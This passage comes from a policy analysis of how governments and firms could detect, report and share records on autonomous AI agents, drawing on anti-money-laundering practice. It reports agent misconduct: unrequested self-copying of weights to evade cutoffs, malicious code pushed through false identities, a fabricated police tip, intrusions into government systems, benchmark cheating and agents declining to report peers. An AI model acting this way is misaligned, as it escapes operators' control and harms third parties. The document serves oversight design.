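A second trigger, also inferred from banks' customer checks, is the lack of an identifiable operator. A name on file isn't enough, since Larkfield's registered owner could be dead. It would be better for the cloud provider or exchange to ask occasionally for someone who can stop the agent, and to report the account if nobody answers. Most honest operators could respond with one email. But the firm has to know that the customer is running an agent. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 68% of surveyed organisations cannot clearly distinguish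 human activity from that of AI agents, and a provider observing its customers from outside would probably do worse.

Copying to new servers is often routine. Ordinary websites start extra copies of their software on busy days, and an agent with too many orders to process might do the same. Copying that no one asked for is a much better trigger, especially if it involves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An agent with its own copy of the weights could keep running after the developer cut off access. A cloud provider could rarely tell wanted copies from unwanted ones, so this duty makes most sense for developers and operators.

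The fourth trigger, a breach of task limits, has the most official backing. On 16 October 2026, America's standards institute (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and cyber defence agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing highly capable agents. The practices use the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order now requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

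As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the controls that keep it under human oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. If the furniture maker told its agent to compare prices and the agent ordered €40,000 of oak, that could well be a control incident, since the practices list unauthorised financial transactions as an example. Nobody would have to show that the agent broke a law or hurt anyone.

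In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. A reporting law based on harm might therefore not cover the case, but the October definition probably would.

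The first of the definition's two weaknesses for this purpose is that "uninstructed" excludes actions that an outside attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a critique by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The critique seems right, because an agency needs to know at once that a stranger's agent is on its server, and it may take weeks to establish who gave the instructions. An exchange could accept reports of both kinds of action and record the cause later.

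The other weakness of a trigger based on task limits is that it works only if the agent has been given a limit to breach. An agent whose operator told it to earn as much as possible and keep the proceeds could become rich without breaching anything. This trigger therefore can't replace one based on holdings.

| Trigger | Who could notice it | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
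| Large holdings | Cloud providers, crypto and payment firms | Growing businesses | Holdings spread over several firms |
| No identifiable operator | The same firms, if they know that an agent is involved | Slow replies, people with good reasons for privacy | A named person who has no real control |
| Uninstructed copying | Developers and operators | Routine software maintenance | Agents that nobody monitors |
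| Breach of task limits | Developers and operators | Badly written instructions | Agents with very broad instructions |

Combining triggers would cut the number of reports. Suppose a country has 200,000 agents with an account or wallet, 5% of them hold more than $25,000, and nobody answers for 2%. Reporting every agent with large holdings would produce 10,000 reports, and reporting every agent that nobody answers for would produce 4,000. If the two characteristics were unrelated, only 200 agents would have both. These figures are invented, and an abandoned agent might be more or less likely to have money. But a small team could look into 200 reports, so the best rule for financial firms and cloud providers is probably to report large holdings for which nobody answers. Developers and operators would report uninstructed copying and other serious breaches.

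### What to put in a report

A developer's report and a bank's would look quite different. The Eurasia Review article proposes a short record of each control incident, which would cover:

- the agent's original task and the tools it had,
- what it did beyond the task, and the evidence for this,
- how somebody detected and stopped it,
- any effect on third parties, and
- the conditions under which the agent, or the test, resumed.

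The record would also separate what the agent did from theories about what it intended, because an agent's own explanation of its conduct may be fluent but wrong.

That record is good for learning from an incident but not for matching it with incidents others have recorded. The FIU model suggests adding shared identifiers, such as company numbers, cloud account numbers and wallet addresses, and the name of someone who can stop the agent. A cloud provider reporting a customer who hasn't responded would have little more than these details and the bill. A common format would also help. Participants at a NIST workshop in May asked for one, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

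Even counting incidents is hard at present. The TechRadar critique says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The critique's own count is over 80. Part of the gap may come from different ideas about what counts as one incident.

Some people hope that agents will report each other. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two new hotlines for such reports. Greenblatt, whose findings on the Hugging Face attack appear above, set up one for agents in closed test environments, according to Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien*. The other is for agents with ordinary internet access. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* counted three early reports from agents, two of them about Hugging Face.

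Evidence on whether agents would use such a hotline is mixed. Diario Popular describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. One found a way to submit answers without solving anything, and many others copied it. Then another agent publicly reported the cheating, and a growing number of agents sided with it. The researchers had told the agents to follow the rules or risk losing their reward. But among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, only about five or six considered reporting the others, and none did. An exchange could treat a hotline report as an anonymous tip. The report would be worth checking against the logs, but too easy to fabricate to justify freezing an account.

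### Agent identifiers and registries

Two firms can compare reports on an agent only if they can tell that the reports are about the same agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID similar to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up a particular Boeing 747 and its history. The ID consists of a unique string for one running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and some attributes. These might include documentation of the system, earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that the instance created or that created it.

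Those links between agents would be especially useful to investigators. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper says the police might also find them without IDs by tracing internet addresses, though it would take longer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that addresses may also fail to identify a particular agent.

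Anyone who receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the supposed issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encryption and digital signatures can do much to establish the first two. For the third, *IDs for AI Systems* suggests adapting methods that tie information about an image's origin to the image. If the checks are weak, an attacker's agent could use somebody else's ID, and an innocent user might have to prove that the agent wasn't theirs.

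People can lend even a secure ID, or pass on whatever they bought with it. Users who run an agent themselves, without an AI company, have nobody to issue an ID unless someone builds a free service for them. A long-lived ID can also reveal a lot about its user, much as tracking cookies do. For these reasons the paper recommends only limited experiments. For example, a bank might ask for IDs when AI systems make large transactions, while agents without IDs could still use most services under tighter limits.

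By 2026, companies were selling some parts of such an arrangement. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which lets a business manage its agents' identities and access, and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents whose first full version the Linux Foundation released in March. A2A includes an "agent card", which helps agents work together by describing what an agent can do and how to contact it, but doesn't have to name the person behind the agent. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* had used the same term for a card that could also identify the agent's user, developer and compute provider.

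Standards bodies are still deciding what an agent's identity should include. NIST received over 500 responses when it asked for views on securing agents, according to its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026). Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds that a large group, including the identity company Okta and the OpenID Foundation, wants agents to have their own verifiable credentials, which a computer could cancel almost instantly. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposed an "Agent Name Service" that would tie agents to domains. In July, the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, launched a group on identity for people and agents with the support of 54 governments, Biometric Update reports.

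The main gap is in tracing authority from a person to an agent and then to the agents it creates. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, finds that no technical standard covers this whole chain and that the United States has no federal law on AI identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends IDs that distinguish individual instances and link each one to the people or organisations it acts for.

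Somebody also has to keep the list that connects IDs to people. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes a registry that ties each agent's identifier to its model version and settings, with the identifier appearing in every log entry. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a system in China that verifies a person once and then lets them register a public key for each agent. Some sub-agents inherit the link to that person automatically. Websites and trading partners don't have to learn the owner's legal identity.

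An exchange could use a similar division. A bank would see only that an agent had a registered operator, and the registry would reveal the operator's name when an authority gave a valid reason. This is easier to defend than a public list, though it requires a lot of trust in whoever runs the registry. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that an overreaching government could use such records to find out who is behind particular agents.

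### Three homes for the work

The fastest option might be to give FIUs a new category of report. They can already question banks and crypto service providers, and the Egmont Group connects 186 FIUs. But many are short of staff and receive far more reports than they can use. They know little about AI, and most would need new powers to question cloud providers. The arrangement could also be unfair to lawful businesses, which would end up in a database that exists mainly to catch criminals. A separate file with its own access rules and an early deletion date would reduce that problem.

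Government AI institutes have the opposite strengths. Their staff can read an agent's logs and may recognise how a particular model behaves. The October practices already call for companies to report control incidents voluntarily to NIST's AI centre, CAISSI, and to the NSA. However, few countries have an institute that can do this work, and those that do exist depend heavily on cooperation. NIST's slides describe its centre's testing of American agents as voluntary. None of the institutes has an FIU's access to bank records. The NSA's involvement may also discourage foreign companies, which could reasonably wonder what else an intelligence agency would do with their reports.

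National cyber security agencies could help fill some of these gaps. In May, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). These agencies are used to handling urgent technical warnings and working with each other, but they represent only five countries.

If governments agreed, a new international body could have exactly the powers it needs. In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and it asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Biometric Update reports that 22 leaders signed, but the United States and China did not. Since most large developers and cloud providers are in those two countries, a body without them would lack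 many of the most useful records.

For now, dividing the work seems better than giving it all to one agency. FIUs could receive reports about money, and an AI institute or cyber agency could receive reports about control incidents and computing capacity. Each country would need a provision that let the two bodies compare identifiers. Reports could get stuck between offices, but the arrangement could start before countries agreed on a treaty.

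### What may cross a border

Most reports should probably stay in the country that received them. If Larkfield's cloud provider reported an unanswered account, officials in country B could send a coded version of the company number to other countries, as FIU.net does with names. Officials would need a match to request details, and a further reason to send the full file.

*Visibility into AI Agents* offers a useful scale for how much a government shares. The government can release totals, records without names or records with names, and it can open all of its files, allow approved searches or answer individual requests. Countries might freely publish how many agents had no identifiable operator but keep the operators of the others confidential. As with FIUs, the sender of a file would have to consent before anyone used it for another purpose, such as tax.

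All of this needs a legal gateway, and the best-known American one is too narrow. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share signs of a cyber threat and ways of defending against it. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that the act shields them from some antitrust and other liability and limits federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity. The act would suit a company reporting an agent that broke into a server, but it would not obviously cover a report of a large wallet with no owner, because there has been no attack. The law firm's summary lists private, federal, state, local, territorial and tribal bodies among those the act helps to share information, but not foreign governments.

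The act will also expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. It lapsed briefly in autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reports that negotiators in early December were discussing a temporary spending bill that would run into late March. Earlier bills of this kind have extended the act, so this one may too.

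According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, Section 1706 of the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech. His objection may have merit, but the repeated deadlines cause problems. Industry groups quoted by Federal News Network say that Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, depends on the act's protections. Any gateway for reports about agents would have to last longer than a few months for companies to build systems around it.

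### Handling an emergency

If an agent is moving money or attacking a server, evidence may disappear before an ordinary request arrives. *Visibility into AI Agents* noted in 2024 that one Google service for customers who didn't want logs kept them for 72 hours. A financial intelligence unit that took the full 30 business days of the Egmont Group's target would answer more than a month after such logs were deleted. The first message in an emergency should therefore ask the company to preserve its records, which is less intrusive than asking to see them.

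The arrangement would next need a way to stop the agent. Within a company, the October practices recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs, pausing similar agents and cancelling any credentials they used. Turning off one machine may not be enough, because an agent can keep acting through other services it has permission to use. Between governments, each country could appoint a contact who answers at any hour and can arrange a short freeze under national law, as some FIUs do for payments. The freeze order should name a particular agent, account or wallet. The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 shows the risk of orders that are too broad for a company to carry out precisely.

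The people affected also need to be told. The October practices call for notifying every party whose systems an agent compromised, even if that party wasn't the final target. But they leave notification to the companies, whose record is poor. According to the TechRadar critique, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and no one detected it for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. If companies also had to tell a national contact, someone outside the company would know that a victim still had to be notified.

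### Channels that governments are discussing

In September, Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026) reported that the United States had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. An alert could prevent one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. The mechanism would probably be used only for a handful of very serious cases, not for a purchasing agent with an unexplained wallet, so it would be closer to a military hotline than to an FIU.

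The Trump administration is working on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Its AI task force discussed progress on 12 November, along with ways for operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, CNA reports. A single federal standard could give other governments one American office to contact, provided the law allowed that office to reply.

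The widest discussion is at the United Nations. In September, Singapore proposed a framework convention on AI safeguards, starting with scientific cooperation on testing and cross-border incident reporting. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration supporting it. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, meant to build support for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update notes that even a convention would leave open whether an international body could enforce anything itself. Agreeing on a common incident report would be easier, because countries could adopt the same form while keeping their own laws on who has to fill it in.

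## Would such an arrangement close the gaps?

Sharing reports about AI agents would help when one country has a record that another needs, but not when nobody made a record or the record doesn't identify anyone. How much sharing helps therefore differs between servers, crypto and companies.

### Servers, wallets and companies

Sharing would probably help most with foreign servers. If a Japanese authority could question the furniture maker's cloud provider and reply to its French counterpart as FIUs do, a French official might learn in weeks, instead of ten months, who pays for the server. But the answer would be only as reliable as the provider's customer checks.

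With crypto, sharing would mainly add names to payments that are already public. Officials in country A could learn Larkfield's wallet address from country C, where a crypto exchange has verified the company, and then look up the balance themselves. If a wallet has never been used with a crypto service provider, no country may have a verified owner's name to share. Two authorities might still discover that they were investigating the same address and could combine their evidence, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

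For companies, the benefit depends on the country's register. A French official can already consult Britain's register for free. The Cayman Islands restrict access to theirs, so a quick answer from the authorities there would be useful. Asking the American authorities about a Delaware company with American owners would help much less, because FinCEN no longer collects those owners' names.

Sharing wouldn't have revealed the Medicare intrusion while it was happening. The Indian Express, in its editorial *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*, describes the governments' own failure to detect OpenAI's agents as the alarming part. With an exchange, Australia might have heard up to 30 days earlier, but still only after the 54 days OpenAI took to notice the intrusion.

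Records may be missing when several companies' agents do one job. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides up a task and chooses specialist agents, often from other companies, while it runs. The business that started the task may not know which agents worked on it. Three countries could each obtain one company's logs and still be unable to reconstruct how the agents' actions combined to cause harm. Srinivasan wants governments to require systems that make these chains of agents traceable. Without such a requirement, countries would have few of these records to share under an agreement.

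### How FATF presses countries to take part

Some countries would not join, and their cloud providers and company registers would stay out of reach. FATF has faced the same problem with money laundering for decades. According to FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, a country's failure to take part in a FATF regional body is itself a reason to review that country.

FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Those on the "grey list" have promised to fix the weaknesses by agreed dates. The "black list" is for high-risk countries, and FATF asks its members to make extra checks on dealings with them. In the worst cases it calls for countermeasures, such as cutting ties with the country's banks. *International cooperation* (2026), from the Finnish financial supervisor Finanssivalvonta, lists North Korea and Iran under countermeasures and Myanmar under only the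 extra checks. The grey list had 22 countries in February, according to Comsure's *FATF Grey List Update* (2026). After two additions and two removals in June and four removals in October, it has 18.

Being on the grey list carries no formal penalty. The pressure comes from foreign banks, which may become warier of handling payments for the country or lending to it.

Countries do respond to being listed. By FATF's own count, reproduced in *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's FIU, it had publicly named 112 countries and territories by October 2024, and 85 of them had made the necessary reforms and left the process. The count can't show how many would have reformed anyway. Morse (2019) found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listing prompted international banks to move resources away from listed states and significantly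 increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing, which is better evidence that listing itself matters.

Passing a law is easier than enforcing it. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that assessors found low effectiveness in 84% of the outcomes they examined in the world's least developed countries. There is even less evidence that these laws and their enforcement reduce crime. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1% and 1.1% of illicit funds, though these estimates don't account for any crime that the rules deter.

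### What listing costs

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that grey-listing reduces bank and investment inflows by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It puts the net cost at about 1% of GDP a year, or $200 million for a $20 billion economy. The effect is larger in emerging and developing economies, where bank inflows fall by about 2.1% of quarterly GDP, compared with 0.9% in advanced economies. Only 40–70% of the loss reverses after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

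Other estimates vary a great deal. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* cites a study that found a fall in capital inflows of 7.6% of GDP, while several older studies found no consistent effect. The effect is hard to isolate because countries are listed for weaknesses that may put investors off anyway, and because banks can see a listing coming and adjust beforehand. Lagarda and Verastegui try to correct for both problems, so their figures seem the most useful, but they did not test whether money laundering fell. Governments may reform because they expect a heavy financial loss, even if the actual loss would be small.

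FATF (2024) responded to complaints about its treatment of poorer countries by giving priority in its reviews to its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It generally leaves out the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk. FATF expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round of assessments.

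### Could a list press a country that hosts agents?

FATF's lists work because almost every country needs foreign banks. A list of countries that refuse to answer questions about agents would have to threaten access to something equally hard to replace. Advanced chips are the best candidate, and leading AI models may be another. The American chip rule of November already requires some foreign data centres to provide information about their customers to get the chips. A group of supplier countries could also make answering other governments' requests a condition.

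Such a list could follow the model of FATF's 2024 changes and start with countries that host a lot of computing capacity. That would spare a poor country with one small data centre and nobody to answer requests. But it would put the United States and China near the top, and the countries best able to exert pressure through chips and models are unlikely to use it on themselves.

FATF adopted an evaluation of the United States in October and, according to The Tribune, will publish it in December. Since the United States has just stopped requiring most companies to report their owners, the evaluation should give some indication of how frank other governments are prepared to be with a powerful member.

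Countries may also see a list as a political weapon. RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* notes the complaint that governments use such lists against countries that lack representation. Lawfare has countered the idea that FATF simply serves American interests by pointing out that the grey list included Turkey, a member of NATO. Bulgaria, an EU member, was on it until October. These examples show that an alliance with Washington isn't enough to keep a country off the list, though they don't prove that the process is fair.

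### Rivals with agents of their own

Neither the United States nor China is likely to reveal which agents its military or intelligence services run. An exchange could exempt government systems, much as FIUs can work together without disclosing their own governments' secret accounts. But another country might then find a well-funded agent with no apparent operator and receive no explanation. A government could also avoid embarrassment by claiming the exemption for a private company's escaped agent.

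Even a report about a private agent can reveal valuable information. If an American agent broke into a server by a new method, a rival could learn from a full account what American models can do and how to copy the attack. A short alert, of the kind the United States has proposed exchanging with China, would reveal less.

Political disputes can also interrupt cooperation. In October 2025, FATF kept Russia's membership suspended (FATF, 2025). An exchange among willing countries is therefore more realistic than a global one, though it would miss any agent whose records were all outside those countries.

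### Why two countries' flags are better than one

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 10 million agents, of which 100 are dangerous, and that a test flags 95% of dangerous agents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The test would flag 95 dangerous agents and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be right. If each flag took an analyst a day to check, checking them all would take more than 400 analysts a full year.

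Suppose instead that authorities investigate only agents that two countries flag, and that the two tests' errors are independent. The chance of both flagging a harmless agent is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000, which leaves about 1,000 harmless agents to investigate. The chance of both flagging a dangerous one is 95% of 95%, or about 90%. Five analysts could do the work in a year, and authorities would miss only about five additional dangerous agents.

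This calculation relies mostly on the assumption that the two countries flag agents independently. They might not, if both buy the same software or if an agent has an innocent habit that looks odd everywhere, such as buying a lot of computing capacity at night. The table shows what happens if a harmless agent that one country flags has more than a 1% chance of being flagged by the other. Detection of dangerous agents stays independent in every row except the last.

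| Rule | Harmless agents flagged | Dangerous agents flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 100,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,050 |
| Two countries, independent errors | 1,000 | 90 | 1 in 12 |
| Two countries, 10% of false alarms recur | 10,000 | 90 | 1 in 110 |
| Two countries, 50% of false alarms recur | 50,000 | 90 | 1 in 560 |
| Two countries with identical results | 100,000 | 95 | 1 in 1,050 |

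Even a 10% overlap multiplies the false alarms by ten. Sharing can itself cause overlap, because country B may flag an agent only because country A said it looked suspicious. The countries should therefore run their tests before comparing results, preferably on different kinds of evidence, such as cloud records in one and bank records in the other.

The two-country rule also requires both countries to have relevant records. If only 60 of the 100 dangerous agents left traces in two countries, the rule would find about 54.

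No one has measured the detection or false-alarm rate of a real test for dangerous agents, and a 1% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. Ordinary financial crime is much more common than the dangerous agents in this example, yet Dolan and Bergin cite an estimate that most suspicious activity reports have no immediate use. A flag from one country should therefore lead only to a minor step, such as an email asking the operator to explain. If 100,000 accounts are flagged, emailing their operators is manageable, but freezing the accounts would do far more harm than most of the agents would.

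### What can wait for an answer

At a press conference covered by The Tribune, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said that stolen money in Thailand can leave the financial system three to five minutes after it leaves the victim's account. Victims take an average of 20 hours to realise they have been scammed. No FIU has received a request by then, and agents can act even faster than the scammers.

Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. An exchange between authorities can supply information, and sometimes authority, but it leaves less time to stop the action. Whether the delay matters depends on the purpose of the exchange.

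| Purpose | Delay it can tolerate | Who could act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the growth of an agent's holdings | Weeks or months | Authorities exchanging records |
| Finding one operator behind many accounts | Weeks | Authorities exchanging records |
| Warning others about a weakness that agents exploit | Hours or days | Cyber security agencies |
| Stopping a transfer | Minutes | A bank, crypto service provider or stablecoin issuer |
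| Stopping an agent that is copying itself | Minutes or hours | The cloud provider, developer or operator |

Countries can track holdings despite delays because holdings often grow slowly. If country A waited six weeks for an answer about Larkfield and the other 49 companies, their wallets would grow by about $200,000, a fairly small addition to the $1.8 million they already hold.

The exchange would be too slow to contain an agent that copied itself. If the agent doubled in number every hour, one copy would become about 1,000 after ten hours and a million after 20. A real agent would probably run out of servers or money first, but even the EU's new one-day limit for urgent requests between FIUs would be too long. Somebody with direct control over the servers would have to act under rules that governments had agreed beforehand. The exchange could then help find any copies that the first response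 missed.

### Objections to sharing

The privacy objection is that most of the people in these records would have done nothing wrong. Ishii (2024) explains in *Information Sharing with the Private Sector* that privacy laws generally call for collecting no more data than necessary, and that compulsory sharing across borders could conflict with them. Automated profiling may also flag legitimate transactions by marginalised groups more often than those by other people. With 100,000 false alarms, even a slight bias would affect many people.

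The usual reply is to compare coded identifiers first, as FIU.net does. This works fairly well for account numbers and balances, but less well for an agent's log, which an investigator may need to read to understand an incident. A personal agent's log might include its owner's medical appointments. It would be better to keep logs in the country that collected them and let that country's experts answer specific questions about them.

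Businesses have secrets to protect too. The furniture maker's records would show what it pays for oak, and a competitor might infer from a large developer's cloud bill that it was about to finish a new model. FIUs already handle similar information from banks, under rules that restrict what the recipient may do with it. A report could also give a range instead of an exact figure. These protections seem sufficient for the furniture maker. A large developer has more reason to worry, because the foreign government receiving the report may want its own country's developers to win.

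Political misuse is harder to answer. In *PH exits FATF grey list*, the Philippine research group IBON accuses the country's government of using compliance with foreign demands as an excuse for a crackdown. It says nonprofits such as the Leyte Center for Development are vulnerable to asset freezes even without evidence of wrongdoing. Rules on agents could be misused in a similar way. A dissident might have good reasons to use one under a false name, and "no identifiable operator" would give a government an ideal pretext for demanding the real name from abroad.

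Governments could harass their critics before any of these standards existed, as supporters of sharing can point out, but a foreign standard makes the harassment look respectable. The sending country should be free to refuse, and any freeze should expire quickly unless a court extends it. Neither safeguard protects people from a government that already has their records at home.

Lawful customers might also lose their bank accounts. If a bank learned that another country had flagged the furniture maker's agent, it might find closing the account cheaper than investigating. FATF opposes this kind of response to its lists. Finanssivalvonta says banks shouldn't cut off whole classes of customers connected with grey-listed countries, and National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* explains that listing alone doesn't oblige American banks to make extra checks on every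 such customer. Yet money flowing into listed countries seems to fall, which suggests that guidance alone doesn't overcome banks' caution.

An authority could reduce this risk by checking a flag itself before telling the bank about it. It could also require the bank to give a reason for closing an account and let the customer challenge it. These protections take staff time, so they are practical only if there are few false alarms.

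### Duties on firms that most agents need

Some alternatives need much less cooperation between governments. One is to put legal duties on the few firms that most agents depend on, such as large cloud providers, developers that offer models through an API, and stablecoin issuers. These firms often serve customers in dozens of countries, so they can internally compare records that governments would need treaties to exchange. If all 50 companies in the Larkfield example rented from one cloud provider, and that provider had to look for linked accounts, it might find them without any country sending a request.

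Such firms can also suspend an account or freeze a wallet in time. But the rule would give private companies a great deal of power over customers who may have no practical alternative, so customers would need a quick way to appeal. The largest firms are mostly American, and other countries would therefore depend on American law or on their own ability to impose conditions on firms that sell to their residents. The rule would also miss agents that use small providers or decentralised markets.

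### Making somebody pay

Liability gives developers and operators a financial reason to watch their own agents. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), two US senators announced a bill in October that would go further and could make both the builders and the business users of agents civilly and criminally liable when the agents hack something.

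Older law already covers some cases. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a business can be responsible for an act it authorised, or for one whose benefits it knowingly accepted afterwards. If the furniture maker's agent ordered too much oak and the firm kept and used it, the firm would struggle to argue that the order wasn't its own. When nobody accepted the act, a victim might sue for negligence. Keith (2026), reporting in *Panel* on a discussion in Washington, says a negligence claim generally requires showing that a company failed to take reasonable precautions and that this failure caused a legally recognised injury. The Medicare intrusion exposed internal files but caused little damage that could be measured in money, so a lawsuit over it might achieve nothing.

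Responsibility is also difficult to divide. Srinivasan notes that when three companies' agents cause harm together, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose new contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. But a customer like the furniture maker can do little about a flaw in the model, and making the customer pay for everything would give the developer less reason to fix it. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, likewise finds that the remaining gaps in liability particularly concern developers.

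Liability doesn't work if nobody can find the defendant or the defendant has no money. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on compensation for nuclear accidents. An insurer would probably want to know what agents a company ran before setting a price, so insurance might also produce some of the missing records. An operator who abandoned an agent would presumably stop paying the premiums too, so any harm it caused might not be covered unless developers also contributed to a common fund.

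### Better locks

Organisations can also protect their own systems, regardless of who runs the agents trying to get in. Removing the exposed access key in Victoria would have kept OpenAI's agents away from the health survey statistics without anyone having to identify the agents, and it would have kept out human intruders too. The Indian Express calls for strict permissions for agents that use government systems.

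Defence can keep up with an attack in a way that an exchange between governments can't. But it is expensive for small organisations, and agents can make many attempts. Dickinson Wright cites reports of more than 16,500 scans against the United Nations. In May, an attack involving hundreds of packages forced RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software, to stop accepting new users temporarily. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. Closing registration may have been right, but it also shut out honest programmers.

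Stronger defences don't reveal an agent that pays for everything it uses. Larkfield's agent doesn't break into anything, so finding the operator's other 49 companies would still take records from several firms, often from several countries.
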